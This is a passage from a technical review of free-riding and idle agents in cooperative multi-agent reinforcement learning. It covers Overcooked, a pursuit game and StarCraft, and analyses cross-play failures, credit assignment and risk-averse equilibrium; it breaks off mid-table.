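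Other algorithms fit the "Nash" label better than IPPO does. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses one, NQ-OVI, as a baseline in its own game based on Overcooked. NQ-OVI estimates the payoffs at each stage of the game and solves for a Nash equilibrium of those estimates. Its agents did poorly with risk-averse partners. At moderate levels of risk aversion, the partners earned around two to three times as much as the NQ-OVI agents. This is evidence that Nash-based play is weak with unfamiliar partners, but it doesn't show that IPPO's idle cooks are playing a Nash equilibrium.

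The closest thing to a best-response test in Overcooked is a comparison method called fictitious co-play, which trained a new agent against 30 frozen partners. This agent also learned to free-ride, which suggests that free-riding does not depend on two agents learning at the same time. But the agent also learned by PPO, with the same training budget as a single IPPO run, so it could have become stuck in the same way. Its partners were also a mixture of beginners and fully trained agents, and the best response to a mixture may not be the best response to any one worker.

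The cross-play matrix can partly test whether a free-riding pair is in equilibrium, without further training. The test starts from a run in which the first player does the work, and replaces the free-rider with the second player from a run where the second player did the work. If the replacement earns more than the free-rider did, the free-rider could have gained by behaving like the replacement, so the original pair was not in equilibrium. SRPO agents can also serve as replacements. The comparison has to use the replacement's own payoff, because an average over the pair would include the other cook's costs. Failing to find a better replacement would be only weak evidence of equilibrium, since the best reply might be a policy that no run produced.

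The kitchen is small enough to test exactly whether standing still is the idle cook's best response to the worker. Two cooks can stand on 24 free squares in 552 ways, each may or may not be carrying an onion, and each of the two sources is either full or empty, which makes 8,832 situations. With the worker's policy frozen, the other cook faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and a standard planning algorithm can compute its best policy on a laptop. If that policy turned out to be standing still, "equilibrium" would be the right word for the idle cook's behavior. The estimate above suggests that picking up an onion would be better.

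## Free-riding in the Tag pursuit game

Qu and colleagues also trained pairs of chasers to catch a runner, and again concluded that IPPO agents learn to free-ride. This game has no penalty for moving, however, so something else must explain any idling by a chaser while its partner runs.

### The rules of the chase

The game is simple_tag_v3 from PettingZoo, a library of test environments for multi-agent learning. It is a descendant of Lowe and colleagues' predator-prey game. Qu and colleagues used two chasers, one runner and two fixed obstacles, and ran each episode for 100 steps. The defaults are three chasers and 25 steps. At each step, an agent pushes itself left, right, up or down, or does nothing.

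The agents start at random positions in a square two units wide. The runner accelerates faster than the chasers and has a higher top speed (1.3 versus 1.0), so a lone chaser that follows it across open ground falls behind. To touch it, the chasers have to cut off its path or exploit its habits.

Those habits can differ a lot between runners. A runner loses points for leaving the square, but far fewer than for being touched. At 1.2 units from the centre along one axis, it loses about 1.5 points per step, compared with 10 for each touch. One runner might therefore learn to escape by leaving the square, and another by circling the obstacles.

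Both chasers receive 10 points when either one touches the runner. The code checks for contact at every step, so a touch that lasts three steps counts three times. If both chasers touch the runner at once, each receives 20 points. Qu and colleagues divided these rewards by 10, so a pair's score is its number of contacts.

They trained the runner first and then froze its policy. From then on the runner was part of the environment, and the only learners were two chasers with identical interests.

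### Thirty pairs, two runners

Qu and colleagues trained 30 pairs of chasers with IPPO, each for about 30 million interactions with the environment, 15 times as many as in Overcooked. The entropy weight was 0.01. They then matched chasers from different runs and played 100 episodes for each pairing. They did this once with the runner from training and once with a runner the chasers had never encountered.

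The IPPO chasers scored well with their own partners and the familiar runner, but their average score fell drastically and their scores varied more with partners from other runs. Changing the entropy weight alone did not make them reliable with new partners.

Their scores also fell drastically against the new runner. The risk-averse SRPO chasers did slightly worse in training but held up much better in both tests, so the drop was probably not just because the new runner was harder for everyone to catch.

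The two performance drops need separate explanations. When a pair stays together and only the runner changes, a worker still has its usual free-riding partner, so mismatched roles can't be the cause. More likely, the chasers had learned to exploit one runner's way of escaping. Qu and colleagues likewise write that IPPO policies can overfit to the runner from training. Only the drop with new partners could be a direct sign of free-riding.

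They also describe free-riding more cautiously in Tag than in Overcooked. They report that IPPO always ended in free-riding in Overcooked, but write that its Tag policies "often encode free-riding" and describe them in a caption as "free-riding like".

### Why δ is zero in Tag

The chasers receive a reward when they hit the runner and no penalty for moving, according to both the code and the game's current documentation, MPE2's *Simple Tag*. So, as in standard Overcooked, δ is zero however the pair divides the work and cannot detect an idle chaser. Qu and colleagues therefore say that Tag is outside the scope of their free-riding theorem, which covers games with private costs.

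Unlike the free-rider in the best-shot game, a chaser in Tag loses nothing by trying, so it would gain from any policy change that added even one contact per episode. An idle chaser can therefore be in a Nash equilibrium only if no change to its own policy would add contacts, given how its partner plays.

A second chaser may add nothing to the score, either because its partner already touches the runner as often as any pair could, or because the frozen runner has a weakness that one chaser can exploit alone. But a faster runner makes this less likely, and each chaser's contacts add to the score, so two chasers can earn more than one.

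Free-riding may also look different in Tag. In Overcooked, standing still was the only action without a penalty. A chaser has no such reason to stand still, and the entropy bonus slightly favours a mixture of actions, so a chaser whose actions make no difference would tend to wander. It could therefore look busy if judged by how far it travels.

### What the cross-play scores can reveal

Qu and colleagues cite the pattern of scores in the cross-play matrix as their evidence for free-riding in Tag. Each entry is a pair's joint score, so it doesn't show which agent made the contacts.

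Low scores off the diagonal could also come from conventions, which are arbitrary but consistent ways of dividing the work. Suppose that in run A the first chaser always circles the obstacles clockwise and the second anticlockwise, and that in run B they do the reverse. All four chasers work hard, but a mixed pair will circle in the same direction and leave the runner an escape route.

Swapping the seats can help tell the two explanations apart. For the free-riding case, suppose the first chaser is the worker in run A and the second is the worker in run B.

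| New pair | If one chaser in each run is idle | If the runs only differ in direction |
|---|---|---|
| First chaser from A, second from B | Two workers, so a good score | Both go clockwise, so a poor score |
| First chaser from B, second from A | Two free-riders, so almost no contacts | Both go anticlockwise, so a poor score |

If agents free-ride, one way of pairing agents from the two runs should do far better than the other, whereas both pairings should do badly if the agents' directions clash. Two workers could still get in each other's way, but they incur no movement penalty for duplicated work, so the contrast should be clearer than in Overcooked.

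The existing matrix contains both seatings of every pair of runs, so this comparison needs no new training. A large difference between seatings would be evidence of free-riding but not proof, because a chaser can be less effective than its partner for other reasons. If both seatings usually did equally badly, free-riding would be a poor explanation for the drop.

### How a chaser could become lazy

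Besides saving effort, the main possible explanation for the chaser's idleness is that it never learned how to help. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, call such agents lazy, citing earlier work by Sunehag and colleagues. They attribute the problem to faulty credit assignment, the process of working out which agent's actions earned a reward.

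In Tag, free-riding could begin with luck. Two untrained chasers rarely touch the runner. A chaser and a runner placed at random in the square would overlap only about 1 per cent of the time, and this runner has learned to flee. The code has an optional reward for getting closer to the runner, but it is switched off, so the chasers learn nothing from a near miss.

If one chaser happens to make the first few contacts, its learning algorithm, PPO, makes the moves that led to them more likely, and it starts to chase. The other chaser receives the same points, so PPO also makes whatever it did just before more likely, such as drifting into a corner, even though those moves contributed nothing.

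As the first chaser improves, the points it earns for both add noise to the second's estimates of which actions are good, much as a busy cook's deliveries do for an idle one. Suppose that moving towards the runner adds an average of $d$ contacts over the next few steps, and that the score over those steps has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. To see the difference at two standard errors, the chaser needs to try each option about

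$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

times. If $d$ is 0.1 and the pair's contacts have a standard deviation of 2, that is 3,200 trials of each option. If the chaser received points only for its own contacts, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then 200 would be enough.

These numbers are invented, and a real policy has to learn what to do in many situations. Still, 3,200 trials is not many in a run of 30 million steps. Noise would slow the second chaser's learning but probably not keep it idle for the whole run.

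A chaser can get stuck free-riding if clumsy help is worse than none. Chasers are solid, so a beginner can block its partner, and it can also drive the runner away just as the partner closes in. Suppose one chaser makes 10 contacts per episode when its partner stays out of the way. The pair makes 9 if the partner helps clumsily, and 14 if it is skilled enough to cut off the runner's escape. A partner that improves by small steps will learn to stay out of the way, because its first attempts to help reduce the number of contacts. More data reinforces this behavior, because the partner never becomes skilled enough for the pair to reach 14.

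Such a pair would not be in a Nash equilibrium, since the idle chaser could gain four contacts by switching to the skilled policy. Idle cooks in Overcooked may have become stuck in a similar way, but there the movement penalty helped discourage them from moving. In Tag, the shared reward alone would have to discourage the idle chaser.

### Evidence from a game without effort costs

Pina and colleagues found idle agents in a simulated StarCraft II battle between two teams of five units. Their agents shared a reward for damaging the enemy and another for winning, with no penalty for moving or shooting. Each agent had its own network and learned by deep Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of every action and favours the one with the highest estimate. They used a version of the game with fewer rewards to make the effect of poor credit assignment easier to see.

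Across 300 episodes with the trained team, only two of the five units fired any shots. The other three roamed around, even though shooting carried no penalty and would have increased their own reward.

The remedy was to pay an agent only when it seemed to have contributed. Each agent $i$ gets a factor $c_i$ (here a causal factor and not a private cost) that is 1 if it helped to cause the reward and 0 if it did not. Its estimate $Q_i$ of an action's value then becomes

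$$Q_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i + \alpha\,\big[c_i\,r + \gamma \max Q_i'\big]$$

where $r$ is the team's reward, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ discounts the future and $Q_i'$ is the agent's estimate for each action in the next situation. With $c_i$ always equal to 1, this is ordinary independent learning. When Pina and colleagues added the factor, all five units learned to shoot, so the idle units had been capable of learning the task.

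They estimated the factor in two ways, one of which was a hand-written rule for each game. In the StarCraft battle, a unit shared in a damage reward only if it had an enemy within range just before the shot. In a grid game where at least two of four hunters must catch a prey together, a hunter got credit only if it could see a prey just before the catch.

The other was a neural network that tested for Granger causality, in which one series of measurements counts as a cause of another if its past values improve predictions of the second. The network tested whether each agent's observations over a successful episode helped to predict the team's reward. The factor that got all five units shooting came from this network.

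Its judgements matched the hand-written rules 87 per cent of the time in the five-unit battle and 95 per cent in a three-unit version, but only 68 per cent in the hunting game. In nearly all its errors there, it credited a hunter that the rule left out. Pina and colleagues consider such errors fairly harmless, because the agent then learns from the team's reward as usual.

Those errors matter most for detecting idle agents, though, because they make a free-rider look like a contributor. The hand-written rules can also credit a unit that has an enemy in range but doesn't fire, or a hunter that watches while two others catch the prey. The 87 per cent accuracy therefore measures agreement with rough rules based on who was nearby.

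Neither test would work well in Tag. Chasers can always observe the runner's position, so a rule that credits every agent with the runner in view would always credit both chasers. An idle chaser can also observe its partner closing in, so its observations would help predict the next contact even if it did nothing to cause it. A test based on observations could therefore wrongly mark the idle chaser as a cause.

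The StarCraft result shows that agents can idle even when effort carries no penalty, and that changing who gets credit can stop this. Tag used a different learning algorithm and had only two learners, so the result doesn't establish that the same thing happened there.

### Idle partners among language models

Qu and colleagues cite evidence that free-riding also arises among large AI models. Their own experiment with language models shows how hard free-riding can be to detect. Two models solve a school maths problem in three rounds. Each first answers alone, then revises its answer twice, each time after reading what both wrote in the previous round.

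The score counts a problem as solved only if both final answers are correct. A model that copies a capable partner would do well by this measure. Its first-round answers are more informative because it has not yet seen its partner's work. If training improved a model's final answers but made its first answers worse, that would suggest it had learned to rely on its partner.

### Replacing one chaser

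Tag has no first round in which each chaser works alone, but an experimenter can create something similar by replacing one chaser and counting the contacts that remain. Let $C_{12}$ be the average number of contacts per episode for the original pair, and $C_{1}$ the number when a substitute takes the second chaser's place. The second chaser's contribution is

$$G_2 = C_{12} - C_{1}$$

and replacing the first chaser gives $G_1$ in the same way. If $G_1$ is large and $G_2$ is close to zero, the second chaser is contributing almost nothing.

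Removing the chaser instead of replacing it would leave its partner's network with 12 inputs rather than the 14 it expects. A substitute that always chooses to do nothing avoids this problem, but it is still a solid object that the runner may steer around. Testing a second substitute that moves at random would show whether the result depends on where the first one stands.

This experiment would need only 4 per cent as many interactions as a single training run. Testing each chaser in all 30 pairs for 100 episodes with each of two substitutes would take 12,000 episodes, or 1.2 million steps.

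PettingZoo already includes a function that counts each chaser's own contacts. These counts are useful but would be misleading on their own, because a chaser that drives the runner towards its partner may be essential even if it hardly ever touches the runner. The two measurements together distinguish such a chaser from a free-rider.

| Who makes the contacts | What happens when a substitute replaces a chaser | Likely explanation |
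|---|---|---|
| Mostly one chaser | Replacing the other changes little | The other chaser is idle |
| Mostly one chaser | Replacing the other causes a sharp fall | The other drives or blocks the runner |
| Both | Replacing either causes a sharp fall | Both work, and each needs the other |
| Both | Replacing either changes little | Either could do the job alone |

If one chaser turned out to be idle, training new partners alongside the working chaser, with its policy frozen, could show whether the idle chaser had failed to learn something useful.

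Rewarding each chaser only for its own contacts would test the role of credit assignment more directly. If idle chasers became rare, the shared reward had probably kept them from learning. The new reward would also discourage a chaser from driving the runner towards its partner, so the total number of contacts could fall even as both chasers became more active.

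## Other reasons agents fail with new partners

In Forced Coordination, one of the standard Overcooked kitchens, neither cook can make and serve a soup without the other. Moving carries no penalty, and a cook that idled would earn nothing, so no pair with a free-rider can do well. Yet when Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) paired agents from different training runs in this kitchen in *OvercookedV2*, the average score fell from 199 to 138. Some new pairs averaged less than one soup per game. Agents can therefore fail with new partners for reasons unrelated to saving effort, and those reasons could also apply in the games of Qu and colleagues.

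### Mismatched conventions

Two agents that always train together can come to rely on a convention that a new partner doesn't share. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested how well self-trained agents play with people. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They then compared agents trained with this human model to agents trained with copies of themselves or within a small population of agents.

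Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant against both the self-trained agents (p = 0.01) and the population-trained ones (p < 0.01).

Carroll and colleagues suggest conventions that may have caused the trouble. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-trained agents used only the top one. An agent would wait for the human to serve soup from that pot while the human was filling the other. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks walk around a central island, agents usually expected movement in one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the task. If the human came the other way, the agent kept bumping into them until the human stepped aside.

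These agents were active but worked in a way that did not fit their partner. There was also one lazy agent, in the sense used here. In one seat of the two-pot kitchen, the agent trained with the human model left most of the hard work to that model. It gained nothing by this, since moving carried no penalty, and Carroll and colleagues blame training that did not work well.

They also considered whether practising with the human model helped only because it behaves more randomly than a trained agent and so exposes its partner to more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because a planning program that can work out a good joint plan from any position also did much worse with the human model than with itself. But they could run the planner in only two kitchens, and much of the drop in its performance seemed to come from planning for a partner that moves faster than people do. They did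 not rule out that training on a wide enough range of situations could recover most of the lost performance.

### Situations never met in training

Gessler and colleagues tested that possibility. They begin with a small game that only appears to be a problem of conventions. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of its two bulbs, the even-numbered one for a cat or the odd-numbered one for a dog. The other player, Bob, sees which bulb lights up and must name the animal.

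Bob can always answer correctly, whichever button Alice presses, so they don't need to agree on a button in advance. Ten pairs trained separately still did badly when their members were mixed, because each Alice had settled on particular buttons and her Bob had never learned what the other bulbs meant. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

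In each Overcooked kitchen, ten agents trained with copies of themselves, and another ten started their training games from more varied situations. These situations were collected by pairing all the agents with each other and saving every tenth moment of their games. Each agent then practised from the saved moments, still only with copies of itself. The process was repeated ten times, and the total amount of training was kept the same.

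| Kitchen | Standard: training score | Standard: cross-play score | Varied starts: training score | Varied starts: cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the cross-play failures come mostly from poor state coverage, meaning the agents trained in too few situations. Varied starts nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination, but 71 of the original 118 points remained in Coordination Ring and 44 of 104 in Counter Circuit, so the paper's claim that they nearly close the gap in all kitchens is too strong.

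However, the gap understates the improvement because the training scores rose too. In Coordination Ring, the agents with varied starts scored 198 with new partners, 93 per cent of what the standard agents scored with their own partners, and no pairing failed completely any more.

Varied starts may also have nudged the agents towards similar conventions, as well as filling gaps in their experience. All ten agents practised from the same pool of saved moments, some of which came from games between them. Although they never trained with each other, they practised in positions that the others' habits had produced. If this made their conventions more similar, state coverage would explain less of the improvement. Drawing the saved moments from a separate group of agents would test this.

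If every training run produces the same habit, the agents will do well with each other in cross-play and still confuse a human. The two kitchens with no gap show this limit of cross-play as a test. One of them, Asymmetric Advantages, has two pots, and Carroll and colleagues saw agents ignore one pot there.

An agent that did its full share in training can also look like a free-rider when a new partner puts it in an unfamiliar situation. When Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, they placed plates on several counters, as human players sometimes do. Some agents then stood still in a corner, and others kept putting down and picking up the same onion, although they could do every remaining step.

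### Kitchens where partners must communicate

Practice in more situations does not help much when partners have to exchange information. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which each cook sees only its surroundings and sometimes only one can see the recipe. Delivering the wrong soup can lose 20 points. Agents trained together invented signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, that new partners did not understand.

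In one of these kitchens, self-trained agents averaged 145 points with their own partners and −81 with new ones. Varied starts raised the score with new partners only to −55. In another kitchen, where a cook can show its partner the recipe by starting to cook it, varied starts raised that score from 36 to 112. How much wider experience helps therefore depends on whether an agent can work out what its partner means from what it sees.

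Every method Gessler and colleagues tried failed in these kitchens, but the problem is now largely solved. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked large language models to write the cooks' policies as code and to make the cooks work well with independently written partners. The models tested each version in games between their own cooks, then revised it. In the kitchen where self-trained agents scored −81 with strangers, policies by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with their own partners and 172 with partners from other runs.

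The weakest result was a fall from 209 to 120, for Claude Opus 5 in a larger kitchen. Chirra and colleagues report that policies by different families of models were also compatible, which suggests that shared habits are not the only reason runs of the same model do well together. Some policies worked out a convention with their partner during the game. New partners can cooperate well in these kitchens, so the earlier failures came from how the agents had learned.

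### How much an agent must know about its partner

Most differences between partners don't matter. A driver needs to know which side of the road other people use but not where they are going. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, make this exact. Two partner strategies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, are strategically equivalent if the same responses are best against both:

$$\pi \sim \pi' \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathrm{BR}(\pi) = \mathrm{BR}(\pi')$$

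Here $\mathrm{BR}(\pi)$ is the set of best responses to $\pi$. Equivalent strategies form a class, and an agent needs to know only which class its partner's strategy belongs to. The best-shot game, for example, has three classes: strategies that contribute less than, more than, or exactly 60 per cent of the time.

Lauffer and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds these classes and ran it on short versions of Overcooked, between 7 and 11 steps long.

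| Kitchen | What the cooks must settle | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Locked In: the onion must enter the pot exactly one step after the tomato | Who takes which vegetable | 2 |
| Schelling: both cooks need the same central square | Who uses it first | 2 |
| Coordination Ring | Nothing | 1 |
| Locked In, with the pot blocking the cooks' view of each other | Who takes which vegetable, and which of three steps the tomato goes in | 6 |

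The cooks in Coordination Ring don't need to agree on anything beforehand, because each can see what the other is doing and adjust in time. This is surprising, since they can choose different vegetables, pots and routes around the island. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge matters only when both agents must choose between incompatible plans at the same moment. Blocking the cooks' view has a similar effect, because neither can wait to see what the other does.

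Coordination Ring is also where Gessler and colleagues' standard agents lost the most points with new partners. If the result for the short version also holds for the full game, those agents failed at something that required no prior agreement. They had learned to go around the island in one direction and did not adjust when a partner went the other way.

Lauffer and colleagues found a single class for this kitchen when they counted only partners that play optimally from every position, including positions reached by mistake. This excludes partners that stand still for no reason, so the result doesn't show that one strategy is best with every possible stranger.

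In Qu and colleagues' kitchen, a cook mainly needs to predict whether its partner will work. A single observation may not be enough, because a partner that is standing still may be about to move. The networks Qu and colleagues used have no memory, so a free-rider cannot detect that its new partner has been idle for 20 steps.

Memory alone would probably not be enough. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained Overcooked agents with memory alongside partners that varied in how quickly they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agents could also tell their partners which of the two tasks to do. With new partners, they outperformed both agents without memory and agents with memory that had trained with only one partner.

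Mon-Williams and colleagues could estimate the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, and the estimates became more accurate as the game went on. They were much less accurate for agents that could not influence what their partner did. An agent trained by IPPO has the same partner throughout training, so it gains little from learning to tell a worker from a free-rider, whether or not it has memory.

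A new partner may also have different preferences from the partners an agent trained with. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), Yu, Gao and colleagues describe a kitchen that accepts onion soup and tomato soup, where the tomatoes are farther away than the onions. They trained an agent with a varied pool of partners, but every partner had learned to make only onion soup. When a human started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and made it worthless.

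### Why the score hides who did the work

Suppose three teams each serve six soups. In the first, one cook makes all six while the other stands still. In the second, each cook makes three alone. In the third, one cook passes onions across a counter and the other cooks them. All three teams get the same score, so the score doesn't show whether a cook was idle or whether the cooks depended on each other's help.

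*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measures how much teammates depend on each other. It describes each action by the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. Two actions by different agents are interdependent if one makes a change that the other requires. For example, when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the second action requires the onion to be there.

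An interdependence counts as constructive if the object also ends up contributing to the goal and doesn't simply go back and forth. Passing an onion that never reaches a soup doesn't count, nor does a cook taking back the onion it just handed over.

Biswas and colleagues distinguish tasks that require cooperation from tasks that one agent can complete alone. Free-riding can succeed only in the second kind. Forced Coordination requires cooperation, but one cook can complete Counter Circuit alone by carrying onions around a long counter instead of passing them over it.

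Researchers tested four kinds of agent built to work with unfamiliar partners: COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. When paired with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120. But COLE pairs averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies per game and HSP pairs only 1.8, so they reached the same score in very different ways.

The agents also played with a simple program that kept putting onions on the counter for its partner to use. COLE left 89 per cent of these onions on the counter, and MEP left 76 per cent. HSP and FCP used none and scored zero.

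A study with 36 people gave similar results. In Counter Circuit, the agents failed to take up 70 to 98 per cent of the opportunities humans created for them, compared with 37 to 41 per cent in Forced Coordination. The score correlated strongly with constructive interdependence where the task required cooperation (0.81), but only weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19).

The rates of missed opportunities may exaggerate how uncooperative the agents were, because any onion placed on a counter counts as an opportunity, even if the human only wanted free hands. More interdependence also doesn't always raise task scores. When Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive interdependence during training, that interdependence increased in all three methods they tried, but task scores stayed about the same.

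The measure also doesn't detect free-riding directly. In the six-soup example, it would be close to zero both for the team with an idle cook and for the team whose members each made three soups. In the kitchen of Qu and colleagues, the written rules let a cook put an onion down only in the pot, so the cooks can't hand anything over, and two workers would score as low as a worker paired with a free-rider. Finding the free-rider there requires each cook's moves and deliveries, or the difference in private costs, δ.

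### Telling the causes apart

Each cause should leave different traces. One useful check, as in Tag, is to swap seats between two runs.

| Cause | Who moves | Which new pairs fail | Does swapping seats help? | Do varied training situations help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | One agent, even in training | Two free-riders, and sometimes two workers that collide | Yes, if it replaces two free-riders with two workers | No, as long as the training partner does the work |
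| Lazy agent | One agent, even in training | Two lazy agents, and sometimes two active ones that collide | Yes, if it replaces two lazy agents with two active ones | Probably, if they show the agent what its actions achieve |
| Mismatched conventions | Both | Pairs whose habits clash | Usually not | A little |
| Unfamiliar situations | Both in training, but one may freeze with a stranger | Pairs that end up in positions new to either agent | Unpredictable | Yes |
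| Different preferences | Both | Pairs that pursue different goals | No | Only if training includes partners with those goals |

Gessler and colleagues tested varied situations only in kitchens where effort carries no penalty, so the entries in the last column for free-riders and lazy agents are predictions. Swapping seats can also change the score for the harmless reason that the two seats come with different jobs. Carroll and colleagues found that switching starting positions mattered most in kitchens where this is the case. Qu and colleagues' kitchen has symmetric starting positions, so a difference in score between seats is more informative there.

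In that kitchen, one IPPO cook avoided moving in all 30 runs, even with its own partner. Clashing conventions and unfamiliar situations would not cause this, because they do harm only when the partner changes. The remaining explanations are laziness and free-riding to save effort. Laziness seems more likely, given the earlier estimate that an idle cook could gain about 100 points by helping.

Varying how training games start could distinguish these two explanations. Some games could begin with the idle cook next to the pot and holding an onion, where one move carries a 0.2-point penalty and earns 10 points. If the cook then also learned to fetch onions in normal games, it had been idle because it hadn't learned what it could achieve. If it delivered the onion it was given but still stood idle in normal games, fetching onions alongside that worker might not be worthwhile.

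Pairs of free-riders make up only about a quarter of the new pairs, so they probably do not explain the whole drop with new partners. Unfamiliar situations probably also contribute, because a worker has rarely had another worker cross its path.

Fictitious co-play agents do badly with copies of themselves even when effort carries no penalty, though Qu and colleagues take their agent's low score with itself as a sign of free-riding. In one kitchen tested by Gessler and colleagues, pairs of fictitious co-play agents scored 35, compared with 145 for self-trained pairs. Gessler and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only with others may find a copy of itself unfamiliar.

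SRPO's advantage over IPPO may also come partly from meeting more situations in training. An SRPO agent trains with an adversary that changes its partner's behaviour, which takes the agent into situations that an IPPO pair would never reach. Training IPPO agents from varied starts in the same kitchen would show how much of the advantage comes from this wider experience.

In Tag, the drop against a new runner probably comes from overfitting to one runner, which is a case of unfamiliar situations. The drop with new partners could come from lazy chasers, clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations, and Qu and colleagues mention both conventions and free-riding. Chasers start each game in random positions, so they practise from varied starts. But their training partner always chases in the same style, and a stranger may lead them into positions they have never seen. Without a record of what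 each chaser does in training, or a comparison of the two seatings, these three explanations fit the published scores about equally well.

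## How risk aversion about a partner removes free-riding

A free-rider depends completely on its partner. In the best-shot game, it earns 1.0 if the worker keeps working and nothing if the worker stops, while the worker earns 0.6 either way. An agent that accounts for its partner possibly slacking off therefore has a reason to do some of the work itself. Qu and colleagues base their remedy on this idea, which they call strategic risk aversion. The agent judges a strategy by how well it does when the partner deviates in harmful but plausible ways. The risk is "strategic" because it comes from the other player's behaviour rather than from chance events in the environment.

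### A pessimistic view of the partner

Mazumdar and colleagues gave the idea its mathematical form in 2025. Each player imagines an adversary that takes over the partner's role and tries to do as much damage as possible, but pays a penalty for straying from what the partner really does. With two players, the first player's risk-adjusted payoff is

$$U_1^{\tau}(x_1,x_2)=\min_{q}\Big[\,U_1(x_1,q)+\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(q,x_2)\Big]$$

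Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the players' strategies, $q$ is the strategy of the imagined partner, and $U_1$ is the ordinary expected payoff. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,x)=\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{x(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if $q$ and $x$ are identical, and infinite if $q$ gives any probability to an action that $x$ never uses. If the real partner contributes 90 per cent of the time, an imagined partner that contributes 80 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.04, and one that contributes 50 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.51. The penalty is therefore small for a slightly worse partner and large for a much worse one. A larger τ gives the penalty less weight, so the player prepares for a worse partner.

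The minimum has an exact formula, which Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, an earlier version of the same work, use to analyse a small game:

$$U_1^{\tau}(x_1,x_2)=-\frac{1}{\tau}\log\sum_b x_2(b)\,e^{-\tau v(b)}$$

where $v(b)$ is the first player's average payoff when its partner takes action $b$. The exponential gives low payoffs more weight than high ones. For small τ, the result is close to the average payoff minus $\tau/2$ times its variance.

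A player that always idles beside the 90 per cent partner earns 0.9 on average. Its risk-adjusted payoff falls to 0.84 at τ = 1 and to 0.6 at τ = 3.4, at which point idling is no better than contributing.

Each player treats only its partner's randomness as a risk, so it isn't penalized for choosing its own actions at random. Mazumdar and colleagues chose this definition because a game whose players dislike all randomness, including their own, may have no equilibrium.

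### Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

Qu and colleagues add the usual entropy bonus, with weight ε, to the risk-adjusted payoff. A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) is a set of strategies in which no player can improve this combined objective by changing only its own strategy. Every game with finitely many actions has at least one RQE. In extreme cases, an RQE reduces to more familiar solutions.

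| Risk aversion τ | Entropy weight ε | What an RQE becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | A Nash equilibrium |
| Close to 0 | Above 0 | A quantal response equilibrium |
| Very large | Close to 0 | Security strategies, where each player maximises the payoff it can guarantee |

In the best-shot game the security strategy is to contribute, which guarantees 0.6. Idling guarantees nothing.

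Mazumdar and colleagues were originally looking for an equilibrium that computers can find, not a way to remove free-riding. They prove that standard learning rules lead to an RQE in any game, whatever its payoffs, if the players are risk-averse enough and their choices are random enough. For some choices of the penalty and the randomising term, the condition is $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 \ge 1/(\tau_1\tau_2)$, so more cautious players need less randomness.

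They also report that RQE can reproduce people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because each game yields only two averages, one per player, and the model has four adjustable numbers to match them. The more informative result is that the values that matched people's play also satisfied the condition for easy computation.

### Risk-averse players in the best-shot game

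Suppose the first player contributes with probability $p_1$ and its partner with probability $p_2$. The first player's average payoff is $1-0.4p_1$ if the partner contributes and $0.6p_1$ if the partner idles, so a partner that idles takes $1-p_1$ away from it. The imagined partner then contributes with probability $q$, where

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\;e^{-\tau(1-p_1)}$$

The left side is the odds that the imagined partner contributes. The exponential shrinks the real odds a lot for a player that does nothing and not at all for a player that always contributes.

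With ε at 0.2 and no risk aversion, the worker contributes 88 per cent of the time and the free-rider 20 per cent. If both have a τ of 0.8, the free-rider prepares for a worker that contributes only 80 per cent of the time, and the worker prepares for a free-rider that contributes 18 per cent of the time. The same degree of caution therefore affects the free-rider much more than the worker.

Each player chooses its probability by the same rule as before, but responds to the imagined partner. The free-rider trusts the worker only 80 per cent of the time, so it raises its own contribution from 20 to about 27 per cent. The worker then has less reason to work and contributes less, which leads the free-rider to contribute more. At τ = 0.8, the worker settles at 71 per cent and the free-rider at 48 per cent. Solving the equations for other values of τ gives the stable outcomes below. The last two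 columns show the average payoff per player, without the pessimism or the entropy bonus. The payoff with new partners is for the case where each seat produces the worker in half of the training runs.

| τ | More active player contributes | Less active player contributes | δ | Task fails | Payoff with own partner | Payoff with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 20% | 0.28 | 9% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
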